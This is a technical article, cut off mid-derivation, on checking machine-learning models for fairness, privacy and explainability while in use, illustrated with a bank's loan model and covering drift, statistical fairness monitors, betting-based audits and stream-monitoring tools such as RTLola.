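# Checking Fairness, Privacy and Explainability of Machine-Learning Models While They Are in Use

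## What is checked, and why a check before release is not enough

A machine-learning model derives a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate the risk of an operation. Organisations that test a model for fairness, privacy or explainability usually do so before release, on a fixed set of data. Runtime monitoring repeats the test while the model is in use, on the people and data it then handles, and reports whether, or how far, the property still holds. The methods come from statistics, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and aviation.

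A bank's model approves or refuses loan applicants from two groups, A and B (the figures are invented). In January, 60% of the applicants in each group would repay a loan. The model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups. It therefore approves 52% of each group and passes a test that requires equal approval rates. Then a large employer of group B closes, and by June only 40% of group B's applicants would repay. The model has not changed, and it still approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. But group B's approval rate is now 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%, which is 14 points below group A's, so the model fails the test it passed in January.

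The scoring model is a machine-learning component, a trained model that works as one part of a larger system. Here, that system is a loan service that also collects forms and pays out money. Fairness is one of the model's non-functional properties, which are qualities of how it does its task other than its accuracy. The January test was an offline certification, an assessment on fixed data that ends in a statement that the model has the property. Each application and the decision it received form an execution trace.

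### Fairness, privacy and explainability as things to measure

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the applicant's group. Demographic parity demands equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Equal opportunity demands equal approval rates among the people who deserve a loan:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

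The two sides are never exactly equal in practice, so a monitor reports the difference between them, which should stay close to zero. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) expresses both measures as differences in a similar lending example.

In June the bank's model has lost demographic parity and kept equal opportunity. That is no accident of the invented numbers, as Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove. If π is the share of a group that would repay, TPR the approval rate among those people and FPR the approval rate among the rest, then

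$$\text{approval rate} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

If good payers in each group still look the same to the model, and so do bad payers, then TPR and FPR don't change. Only π changes, and equal opportunity is preserved exactly. Demographic parity is preserved only if the model is no better than a coin toss or the changes in π for the two groups have one particular ratio. The bank's model has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, so the two repayment shares would have to change by the same number of percentage points. These results depend heavily on the assumption that each kind of payer still looks the same to the model. If a recession causes applicants who used to look safe to default, TPR can change as well, and equal opportunity may be lost too.

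Privacy needs a different sort of definition, because the people at risk are mostly those whose records trained the model. In membership inference, an attacker works out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in the training data. If the training data were a list of defaulters, that answer alone is damaging. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can find out this way. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

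$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

With a small ε, the procedure produces nearly the same spread of models whether or not any one person took part; δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and δ = 0 gives the "pure" form. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the definition as a lower limit on an attacker's error rates. If F is the chance of naming an outsider as a member and N the chance of missing a real member, then both F + e^ε·N and e^ε·F + N must be at least 1 − δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who wrongly names 5% of outsiders can identify at most about 14% of members. At ε = 5 the limit is above 99%, which is hardly any protection, so a claim of differential privacy means little without its ε. The guarantee also applies to the procedure that made the model, so nobody can confirm it from a handful of the model's answers.

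For explainability, the usual measure is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose the bank's score starts from a fixed base, adds half a point per thousand of yearly income, subtracts one point per thousand of debt, and adds two points per year in the current job. The average applicant earns 40,000, owes 10,000, has four years in the job and scores 60. Someone who earns 60,000, owes 18,000 and has five years in the job scores 64. Attribution splits the four-point difference into +10 for income, −8 for debt and +2 for the job. When a model's features interact, the split depends on the order in which they are changed, so a common method, the Shapley value, averages over every possible order (six for three features). A monitor can then check whether debt's contribution jumps from one month to the next for similar applicants.

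It is much harder to tell whether a given attribution is right. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) cites research in which explanations misled their readers and small manipulations of the input distorted the explanations. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) describes a wider difficulty, which is that explainability, fairness and robustness all lack a rigorous definition that everyone accepts. It concludes that the definition of such a property has to include the way of verifying it. Fairness, for example, can be checked only once it is defined by something measurable, such as an approval gap under five points over the last month's applicants.

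### Why inspecting the code says little

In classic software certification, as Anisetti and colleagues describe it, an authority names a property, a target and a way of collecting evidence. An accredited laboratory collects the evidence, and the authority awards the certificate if the evidence supports it. This works well when the code alone determines how the software behaves. For example, a reviewer who finds a line that refuses applicants under 18 knows that a 17-year-old will be refused. A scoring model's code instead multiplies inputs by weights learned from the training data. The same program can therefore produce a fair model from one set of records and an unfair model from another, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code whether a given model is fair.

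One remedy is to examine more than code. Anisetti and colleagues propose separate assessments of the training data, the training process and the finished model, and try them on a program that detects malicious software. The training data passed because they found no planted samples in it. The process failed because it included neither of the two hardening techniques they required. The model also failed, missing every piece of malware that they had altered to evade it. Someone who had examined only the data would have certified a detector that a competent attacker could evade.

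Developers normally test a model on a part of their data that they held back from training, so the test measures performance only on data that resembles the training data. Engineers can test ordinary programs by deliberately generating unusual inputs. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that this fails for deep neural networks, because generating a realistic sample of everything the network might receive is as hard as training a perfect network. They propose taking the test cases from the running system instead.

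### What can change after release

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between the data and the correct answer. The people may change, as they did at the bank. If only the mix of inputs shifts, this is called virtual or covariate drift; if the share of each correct answer shifts, it is called label shift. Real drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same income and debt, for example, now go with a different chance of repayment. It can be sudden, gradual or seasonal.

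The surrounding system can change too. For example, a data supplier might start sending monthly income instead of yearly income, which shifts the inputs even though people's incomes have not changed. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that a model retrained on such a fault adapts to an error. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) add in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not in itself show how it affects the model. The system may even cause the change, since past decisions can alter who turns up later, as Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Fairness*. A bank that refuses most applicants from a neighbourhood will soon receive fewer applications from it.

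Finally, the operator may change the model by retraining it, often to correct drift. The best evidence on how this affects fairness comes from surgery. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, using operations from 2013 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They then tracked the models every quarter to 2023, over nearly 1.6 million further cases. In the unchanged models, the accuracy gap between female and male patients widened for all three outcomes. They corrected a second set of models whenever overall calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) worsened. For readmission, the corrections returned the accuracy gap to near its original size. For pneumonia, they did not change the accuracy gap, and they improved calibration mainly for men, which reversed a narrowing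 of the calibration gap that drift had produced. The study is exploratory, many trends were tested, and women made up only about 9% of the cases, so the individual results deserve some caution. Still, the study gives strong reason to doubt that one assessment, or routine retraining, keeps a model fair.

Input drift can be detected without ground-truth labels, the correct answers for past cases, but detecting real drift usually requires them, so late labels delay it. *What Changed?* (2026), a test of one drift detector, reports that holding labels back by 1,000 samples moved the detection of real drift from 1,300 samples to 2,300, and holding them back by 2,000 moved it to 3,300, while the detection of input drift did not move. Loan defaults take months or years to appear, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted. So in June the bank can see at once that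 demographic parity no longer holds, but it cannot yet confirm that equal opportunity has held. It may not even know who belongs to group B, because data protection law may stop an organisation from collecting the sensitive attribute, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. Medicine often uses a quicker stand-in for the label, such as readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days, an example from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

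### From aircraft to loan decisions

Checking a system while it runs is an old idea, known in computer science as runtime verification, after a workshop in 2001. It grew out of formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that programs behave correctly. Proving that a large program can never break a rule is often infeasible, but checking the current run takes little computation. A typical rule is that a program must not request the next item from a list before checking that there is one. The monitor for such a rule is a small machine with a few states, and it can report a violation after a single forbidden step.

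Aviation combined monitoring with a response to what is observed. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA report (Brat and Pai, 2023), uses "runtime monitoring" for the observing alone and "runtime assurance" for monitoring together with the action it triggers, such as an alarm, a shutdown or a switch to a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

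The design behind such systems, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle. In a simpler example, a fast, unproven program sorts a list, and the system checks the result. If it is out of order or late, a slow, proven program does the job instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on this architecture for machines with learned controllers.

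Fairness fits this pattern badly in two places. Anyone can check a sorted list on sight, but no single decision shows a disparity between groups. One refusal in group B is consistent with perfect fairness, and so are ten. Henzinger and colleagues note that the classic monitors with a finite number of states cannot check statistical properties at all; a fairness monitor has to count, estimate, and attach a margin of error. With the bank's June approval rates and 20 applicants per group, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 16 points, more than the gap itself. With 100 per group it is 7 points, and with 1,000 about 2. The stretch of traces behind one verdict, the evaluation window, is therefore a compromise, since a long window gives a precise answer about a situation that may have passed. (If staff look at the figure every day, the margin also has to allow for the repeated looking,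 which is the job of sequential tests.)

The bank also lacks the kind of backup the aircraft had. The F-16's system acted before the impact, whereas a fairness monitor works from decisions that people have already received. The bank has no equivalent of the 747's control laws, either. Going back to last year's model would not obviously help in June, because the applicants had changed, not the model.

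### The assessment cycle

For all these differences, most of the methods share one cycle of five steps. At the bank it runs as follows.

1. Record the traces. The service stores each application, the decision, the applicant's group where the law allows it, and later the outcome of the loan. The store is itself a privacy risk.
2. Compute a score over the evaluation window. For June, the demographic parity gap is 52% minus 38%, or 14 points.
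3. Compare the score with a limit that the bank set beforehand, say five points, and take the margin of error into account. With 100 applicants per group, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 28 points and settles nothing. With 1,000 it runs from about 10 to 18, and the model has failed.
4. Respond. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish four actions: carry on, retrain, alert a person, or roll back to the earlier model. They allow retraining only when a detector has signalled drift, enough labels have arrived and performance has measurably dropped. On 13 data streams this caution brought no general advantage, and where retraining was cheap, policies that simply retrained a lot came out ahead. Two further responses suit fairness in particular. A shield is a small program that may change a decision before it takes effect, and model substitution, the approach of *Continuous Management of Machine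 Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2023), replaces the model with another one trained beforehand.
5. Keep the evidence: the traces, the limit, the verdict and the action. An auditor needs them to check the bank's account of what happened in June, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues want engineers to search the same logs for failures that the monitor missed.

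## What can be proved about a fairness monitor

The third step of the assessment cycle compares a measured gap with a limit and allows for a margin of error. How wide the margin must be, and when it can be trusted, are mathematical questions. *Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) was an early attempt to build the answers into software. Programmers already write assertions such as x > 0, and the program stops if one is false. The paper lets them attach a fairness rule to a decision procedure in the same way. For example, a rule can require that minority applicants be selected at more than 0.8 times the rate of everyone else.

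A single decision can't show that a rule about rates has been broken, so their Python library counts decisions in the background and reports a violation once it reaches a level of confidence that the programmer has chosen. To check a rule about groups, the library needs only a few running totals, but to check that similar applicants receive the same decision, it has to keep every past application and compare each new one with all of them. The statistics also rely on the assumption that applicants arrive independently from a population that does not change, which failed at the bank in June. Much of the later work is on weakening that assumption.

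Cano and colleagues define a monitor as a function that takes the decisions made so far and returns an interval that should contain the true fairness value. For a bank, this value depends on the approval probabilities behind its decisions, which the bank has to know to say anything about the next applicant. The approval gap among past applicants needs no interval because the bank can calculate it exactly from its records.

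### The simplest interval

Suppose that n applicants from one group arrive independently and that the model approves each with the same probability p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share of approvals, p̂, lies at least w away from p:

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge w) \le 2e^{-2nw^2}$$

Let δ be the chance of error that the bank will accept (it has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for w gives the half-width of the interval:

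$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Estimating the gap between two groups requires two such intervals. For 95% confidence in the gap, the bank can allow each interval a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. With 1,000 decisions per group, each half-width is √(ln 80 / 2,000), or 0.047, and the bank knows the gap to within ±0.094. To know it to within ±0.05, the bank needs about 3,500 decisions per group. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, the bank needs about 70,000 decisions in all.

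For June's figures, with 1,000 applicants per group and a measured gap of 14 points, Hoeffding's interval runs from 4.6 to 23.4 points. Its lower end is just below the five-point limit, so it narrowly fails to show a breach. The usual textbook approximation gave 10 to 18 points for the same data. Hoeffding's interval is wider because it holds for any approval rate and any sample size, while the approximation is reliable only for large samples.

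Some of the extra width is avoidable, though. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the two groups' data are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound than two separate intervals do. Applying it directly to the bank's gap gives ±0.061 with 1,000 per group, which is enough to show the breach. It also reduces the number needed for ±0.05 to about 1,500 per group, or 30,000 decisions in all.

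Checking equal opportunity takes more data, because only applicants who would repay count towards it. In June they make up 40% of group B, so getting 3,500 of them takes about 8,750 applicants from that group alone. The bank would also have to know which applicants would repay, and these labels are slow and often expensive to get.

### Why repeated looking goes wrong

The guarantee so far is pointwise, meaning that the interval contains the true gap with probability 1 − δ at any one moment chosen in advance. Few people check a monitor only once, though. Suppose the bank computes a new 95% interval every month from that month's applicants. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true gap, so the chance of at least one miss can reach 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, within a year and 95% within five years.

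Pooling all the data since release makes successive intervals more alike, but it doesn't solve the problem. Henzinger and colleagues prove this with a fair coin. Score heads as +1 and tails as −1, and let S be the sum after t tosses. The true average is 0, and Hoeffding's interval around the observed average misses it whenever

$$|S| > \sqrt{2t \ln(2/\delta)}$$

By the law of the iterated logarithm, such a sum comes close to √(2t ln ln t) again and again. Because ln ln t grows slowly but without limit, it eventually exceeds the fixed number ln(2/δ), and the sum crosses the boundary. The interval is therefore wrong at some point with probability 1, even though it is right at any given point with a probability of at least 95%.

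The argument gives no reason to expect the error soon. At δ = 0.05, ln ln t exceeds ln(2/δ) only after e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) tosses. An error may come much earlier, but the theorem alone does not show how often that happens.

A uniform guarantee covers all moments together: with probability 1 − δ, the interval is never wrong. Statisticians call a series of intervals with this property a confidence sequence. The plainest way to build one is to ration the error. The look after decision t gets an error allowance of 6δ/(π²t²). The allowances for all the looks, however many there are, then add up to at most δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. A more economical method, known as stitching, divides time into blocks of geometrically growing length and rations the error by block instead of by look. Cano and colleagues use a stitched half-width of

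$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{1.1\left(2\ln\left(\pi \ln t/\sqrt{6}\right) + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{t}}$$

With this formula for each group, the bank needs about 16,600 decisions per group to know the gap to within ±0.05. Plain rationing needs about 19,700, and the single look needed 3,500. Being able to look at any time therefore takes nearly five times as much data here as looking once. A bank that watches a dashboard and acts when the figure looks bad has reason to collect the extra data, but an auditor who visits once a year on a fixed date has little reason to.

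### Betting against the model

Often the bank doesn't need the size of the gap at every moment. It needs an alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, construct one from an imaginary game. A sceptic who suspects the model of unfairness starts with 1 unit of money. In each round she bets on the next pair of decisions, one from each group, before she sees them. If Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, her wealth K changes as follows:

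$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t(\hat{Y}^A_t - \hat{Y}^B_t)\right)$$

The number λ is her stake, and its sign determines which group she bets on. At λ = 0.2, her wealth grows by 20% if the model approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B. It shrinks by 20% if the reverse happens, and stays the same if both get the same decision. If the model is fair, the gains and losses balance, so no choice of stakes can make her wealth grow on average.

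She is therefore unlikely to make a large fortune. If she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, she could stop whenever she got there, and her average wealth would exceed the 1 unit she started with, which is impossible in a fair game. Ville's inequality generalizes this: if the model is fair, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The test therefore raises the alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% error rate. Because this bound covers every round, the bank can check the result after each pair and stop when it likes.

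Between January and June, the share of pairs favouring A rose from 25% to 32%, and the share favouring B fell from 25% to 18%. At the June rates, with a constant stake of 0.2, the sceptic's wealth grows at a typical rate of 1.8% per pair and takes about 170 pairs to reach 20.

This version reacts to any gap, however small. To allow gaps of up to five points, Chugg and colleagues subtract that limit from the outcome of each bet. They also run two games, one for each direction, and raise the alarm when either reaches 2/α, or 40. Detecting June's gap then takes about 455 pairs at the same stake. This is better than Hoeffding's two intervals, which were still inconclusive with 1,000 applicants per group and were valid for only one look.

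The comparison flatters the bet somewhat, because a stake of 0.2 suits June and nobody would have known that beforehand. The actual method starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it by a standard learning rule as results come in. Chugg and colleagues prove that the average wait is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

where Δ is the true gap. Half the gap takes a little over four times as long to detect. With a permitted gap, what counts is the distance between the true gap and the limit, so a model that exceeds a five-point limit by half a point may go undetected for a very long time.

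The test tolerates drift better than a simple interval does. If the model is fair for the first n rounds and a gap then opens and stays open, the average wait for an alarm is at most n plus a term of the same order as before. If the gap closes again, an alarm is not guaranteed. An alarm rejects the hypothesis that the model has been fair all along, so it does not show that the model is unfair today. The method also works on data collected for another purpose, as long as the sampling probabilities are known or can be estimated within known limits, but the stakes must then be smaller and the test takes longer.

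Chugg and colleagues tried the method on recorded data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. They trained ordinary models that violated equal opportunity, by about 3 points on the credit data and 6 on the insurance data. They compared the method with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the measured one. They applied the permutation test to successive batches of decisions in two ways.

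Without correction for repeated testing, the permutation test raised far more false alarms than its nominal rate allowed. This result adds the practical evidence that the coin argument lacked. The uncorrected test sometimes stopped sooner than betting, but only with a very high false-alarm rate. A second version of the test halved the permitted error with each new batch, which kept false alarms down but made it slow. Betting stayed within its error rate, and at any given false-alarm rate it almost always stopped first.

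They also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds on the census data. In quite a few runs, even the corrected permutation test then had a false-alarm rate above the 10% limit they had set, while the betting test remained valid. The permutation test shuffles the data, which is valid only if the order doesn't matter, and that is no longer true once the model has changed.

The results are good evidence against repeatedly using tests designed to be run once. They are weaker evidence about how betting compares with other sequential tests, which the experiments did not include. The experiments also used labelled data, and a lender would not yet have those labels.

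### Decisions that depend on earlier events

A bank's decisions are not always independent of one another. Henzinger and colleagues, in the 2025 paper with the coin proof, model the bank and its applicants as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state. One state might be "an applicant from group B has arrived", followed by "approved" or "refused". The monitor isn't given the probabilities. If it observes every state, the only assumptions it needs are that the probabilities stay fixed and that the process keeps returning to each state, within a finite time on average.

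The method considers one state at a time. In the run 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, the process leaves state 1 three times, for 2, then 1, then 2. To estimate how often state 2 follows state 1, the monitor records these as yes, no, yes. These results behave like independent tosses of one coin, even though the run as a whole does not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. For a gap between two groups, the monitor pairs their results and estimates the difference directly. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky had computed an interval for each probability and then combined the intervals, which loses more precision the more terms a rule has.

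Henzinger and colleagues tested these monitors in simulations of a lender and of a college. For the lender, they measured demographic parity and equal opportunity. The college sets a cutoff grade, and applicants can pay for tuition to reach it. There they measured the "social burden", the average amount that truly qualified students have to spend. The 95% intervals were centred on the true values, and an update took between 13 and 54 microseconds on average on a 2017 laptop, which is negligible for a bank. But the simulated lender was built as a Markov chain, so the experiments can't show that a real lender is one.

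The problem becomes much harder if part of the state is hidden, for instance if the monitor receives each applicant's group and decision but not the credit score. Cano and colleagues give an example with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one 10%. The system tosses one of them for a very long time before it switches to the other. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. A monitor that treats the tosses as independent will report a strong bias with high confidence during the first long stretch.

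To avoid this, Henzinger and colleagues make two further demands, besides ruling out processes that move in a fixed cycle. The first is a stationary start: the process must already spend its time among the states in its long-run proportions. They argue that any system that has run for long enough meets this condition. The bank in June does not obviously meet it, since a closed employer has just changed the proportions. The second is a known upper bound on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps the process needs to forget where it began. Write τ for this bound. In the simplest case the half-width becomes

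$$w = \sqrt{\frac{9\tau \ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

which is Hoeffding's formula with an extra factor of 9τ under the root. The monitor therefore needs 9τ times as many observations for the same precision.

A lending simulation with 171 hidden states used a deliberately cautious bound of about 170,600 steps. After 700 million steps, the estimate of the approval gap had almost stopped changing, but its guaranteed interval still ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. With this bound, a precision of ±0.1 is calculated to take about 10¹² observations. A lender with a million applications a day would need about 2,700 years to collect that many.

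In a small artificial example, by contrast, a bound of about 7 steps gave much narrower intervals than a cautious bound of 205. The guarantee is correct in both cases, but useful only to someone who already knows a good deal about the process. The updates also varied more in duration here, averaging 18 and 47 microseconds for the two properties tested, but the slowest took 3.2 seconds.

### Populations that respond to decisions

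The probabilities stay fixed in both of those settings. In the 2023 paper by Henzinger and colleagues, the population can change in response to the decisions. A borrower's credit score rises by one point after a repayment and falls by one point after a default. Each such event moves the average score of a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor tracks the difference between the two groups' average scores, which reflects a longer-term kind of fairness than equal approval rates.

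The monitor removes the known changes from the scores it has seen, averages the results to estimate where the group started, and adds the changes back. A plain average of the scores would be out of date, because the early ones were seen before the population changed. Say a group has 100 members and the first three applicants have scores of 6, 4 and 5. The first two repay, and each repayment raises the group's average by 0.01. Subtracting the earlier changes from each score gives 6, 3.99 and 4.98, which average 4.99. Adding back 0.02 gives a current estimate of 5.01. The paper proves that this estimate is right on average and gives an interval around it that has only a pointwise guarantee.

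The method depends on a known "change function", which specifies how each event shifts the group's average. The monitor must also observe the score, the decision and the repayment, which the model treats as happening in a single step. The bank might accept that simplification for decisions that affect its own borrowers. But the change function has no entry for the employer's closure, which was an outside event, so the monitor would keep calculating with figures that no longer described the applicants.

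In simulations, the intervals followed the true values. The first simulation had one lender that maximised its profit and another that did so while keeping to equal opportunity, and the monitor took about 3 microseconds per update. In the long run, the profit-maximising lender produced the fairer distribution of credit scores. Earlier studies had found the same effect, and the paper's introduction explains that it can arise when people who are likely to default receive loans, because their scores fall if they default. A monitor of approval rates alone would have missed this. In the second simulation, an agency divided its inspectors among several places, and incidents became rarer where it sent more of them. The monitor compared the chances of discovering an incident in two of the places, taking about 28 microseconds per update.

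### Fairness in the long run

Each of these guarantees rests on some assumption about how the world may change. Cano and colleagues show that such an assumption is unavoidable for long-run guarantees. Suppose one coin always lands tails up to some step k and heads afterwards, while another always lands tails. The long-run share of heads is 1 for the first coin, whatever k is, and 0 for the second. A monitor that has recorded only tails can't distinguish the two. To be correct for both, its interval must contain 0, 1 and everything in between, which makes it uninformative.

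More data doesn't help, because k can always lie beyond the last observation. The bank's model could have equal approval rates for ten years and then refuse everyone in group B from tomorrow. The long-run value may not even exist. Henzinger and colleagues (2025) describe a sequence of zeros and ones, in blocks that double in length, whose running average swings between one third and two thirds for ever.

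Over a short horizon the past does limit what can happen to an average, though in a rather hollow way. After 10,000 decisions on group B, the next 100 can move the group's overall approval rate by at most one point, whatever the bank does. It could refuse all 100 and still stay within that bound. (A shield could hold the running average near a target indefinitely, but it does so by changing decisions.)

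Anyone with the execution traces can check by counting that the approval gap over the last 10,000 decisions was three points. A certificate that the model will treat both groups equally next year is partly a claim about future applicants, the local economy and the bank's own policy, so no number of past decisions can support it without an assumption about how these conditions may change. The certificate should state that assumption in a form that a monitor can check. If the bank's January certificate had been based on the assumption that the share of good payers in each group would stay within five points of its January value, the fall from 60% to 40% in group B would have ended the certificate as soon as reliable repayment data showed the change.

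## Experiments on recorded decisions: detecting and correcting unfairness

Proofs about monitors rely on assumptions about the applicants. Researchers test monitors on real cases mostly by replaying old ones, feeding stored records to the monitor one at a time as if each person had just arrived.

A popular dataset for these experiments comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years and is meant to help judges set bond and decide on sentences. The news organisation ProPublica examined its predictions for Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) sorted the same records by date and ran a monitor on them. The monitor tested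 equalized odds, a stricter criterion than equal opportunity. In this test, the share of defendants rated high-risk could differ between groups by at most 10 percentage points, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not.

The monitor gave no verdict for the first two years, because it takes that long to confirm that a defendant has stayed out of trouble for two years. It raised an alarm less than a month later, and the gap stayed far above the limit.

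A month is fast, but the alarm would have come in early 2015, too late for the defendants in the data, who were all screened in 2013 and 2014. Baumeister and colleagues answer that courts use such tools for many years, so two years without a verdict matter little. That is a fair answer for later defendants, provided that the tool and the people it screens don't change much in the meantime.

Replays work well for measuring such delays, how often a monitor raises an alarm and how much computing it needs. Anyone can repeat them with different settings on the same cases. But the people in the file can't react to decisions, so a replay contains the same applicants whatever the bank decides. A replay can also supply labels sooner than a bank would get them, or for people a real bank would have refused. Except in the COMPAS and Google Play replays, the experiments described here draw cases at random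 instead of in date order, so the population never drifts during a run.

### Writing a fairness rule for a stream of decisions

The COMPAS monitor uses RTLola, a language for checking streams of data that engineers have also used on unmanned aircraft. An RTLola rule consists of input streams, output streams and triggers. Input streams hold the raw events, such as a screening or a new offence. Output streams hold values calculated from those events, such as each group's share of high-risk ratings. Triggers raise an alarm when a given condition becomes true.

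The original COMPAS rule took 30 lines to match each offence with the right screening, wait out the two years and count the results by group. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, added operators for conditional probabilities to the language and built a tool around it that plots the values as they change. With these operators, a five-point limit on the bank's approval gap fits on one line:

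```
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: group_a) - approved.prob(given: group_b)) > 0.05
```

The part of the COMPAS rule that deals with reoffenders shrank from 30 lines to 13, and from seven output streams to three. The two printed versions behave slightly differently, although the paper describes their behaviour as the same. The old version counts a reoffender only at the end of the two years, while the new one counts each reoffence on the day it arrives. The new version also drops a safeguard against early false alarms.

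That safeguard is a form of smoothing. If s of the first n applicants in a group were approved, the monitor can estimate the approval rate as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{s + kq}{n + k}$$

where q is a guess made beforehand and k is the number of imaginary past cases that the guess is worth. Say a company refuses its first four female applicants. The raw rate is 0%, but with q = 0.5 and k = 24 the estimate is 12/28, or 43%, and no alarm goes off. As real cases accumulate, the guess matters less and less.

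RTLola's name for k, "confidence", is misleading because FairMon's alarms have no confidence bounds, and none of the pointwise or uniform guarantees apply to them. The trigger only compares an estimated gap with a limit. Suppose every applicant to a company, male or female, has a 50% chance of being hired. After 100 applicants of each sex, the smoothed gap will exceed 10 points about 8% of the time by chance alone. The probability that it has done so at least once is higher, because the monitor also checks the gap after earlier decisions.

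In the 2025 paper's simulations, the results depended heavily on k. An invented company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women set off constant alarms from about the 85th time step, while one that hired 50% of both set off none. A second simulation modelled a university that allocates seminar places, with a 10-point limit on the gap between the sexes. At k = 80, allocating places at random caused 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to even out acceptance rates, but at k = 30 only about six times as many. Baumeister and colleagues advise choosing k and the limit by simulation, which requires an estimate of the number of applicants.

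Computing time is less of a concern. RTLola was faster than both an ordinary database and one designed for streams. The ordinary database took more than 100 seconds to process 500 applicants when the rule also depended on which seminar they had applied for.

FairMon's newest material comes from content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must give reasons for each moderation decision, and a public database collects these statements. Instagram alone reported about 5.5 million decisions on one day in November 2025, and downloading them took 111 minutes. Requesting only the roughly 380,000 relevant ones from the server cut this to eight minutes.

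Baumeister and colleagues compared how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically in three languages during December 2025. For Italian and English, the daily share of automated moderation was above 90% all month. For German, it varied widely and often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it came close to 100%. They suggest that too few human moderators may be fluent in some languages, and the weekend pattern does look like an effect of staffing.

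It is unclear whether anyone was treated unfairly, because the records don't show which decisions were right and the kind of content may differ between languages. If there were few German cases each day, the share would also vary widely, and without a margin of error we can't tell how much of the variation is chance. The rule itself is hard to check because the paper's appendix contains a version of the COMPAS rule instead.

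### An outside auditor with a limited number of questions

An operator sees every decision, but an outside auditor may only have the option of submitting test cases and reading the outputs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies an auditor who has at most 4,000 queries and a regulator who tolerates a gap of up to five points. After each output, the auditor can declare a violation, declare compliance or send another query.

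The method compares two explanations of the answers so far. Let the model approve s_A of n_A people from group A, and s_B of n_B from group B. If the true approval rates were p_A and p_B, each approval in group A would have probability p_A and each refusal 1 − p_A, and likewise for B. Multiplying these probabilities over all the answers gives the likelihood:

$$L(p_A,p_B) = \prod_{g \in \{A,B\}} p_g^{s_g}(1-p_g)^{n_g-s_g}$$

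The auditor finds the pair of rates that fits best among all pairs more than five points apart, and the pair that fits best among all the others. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

$$\Lambda = \ln \frac{\max_{|p_A-p_B|>0.05} L(p_A,p_B)}{\max_{|p_A-p_B|\le 0.05} L(p_A,p_B)}$$

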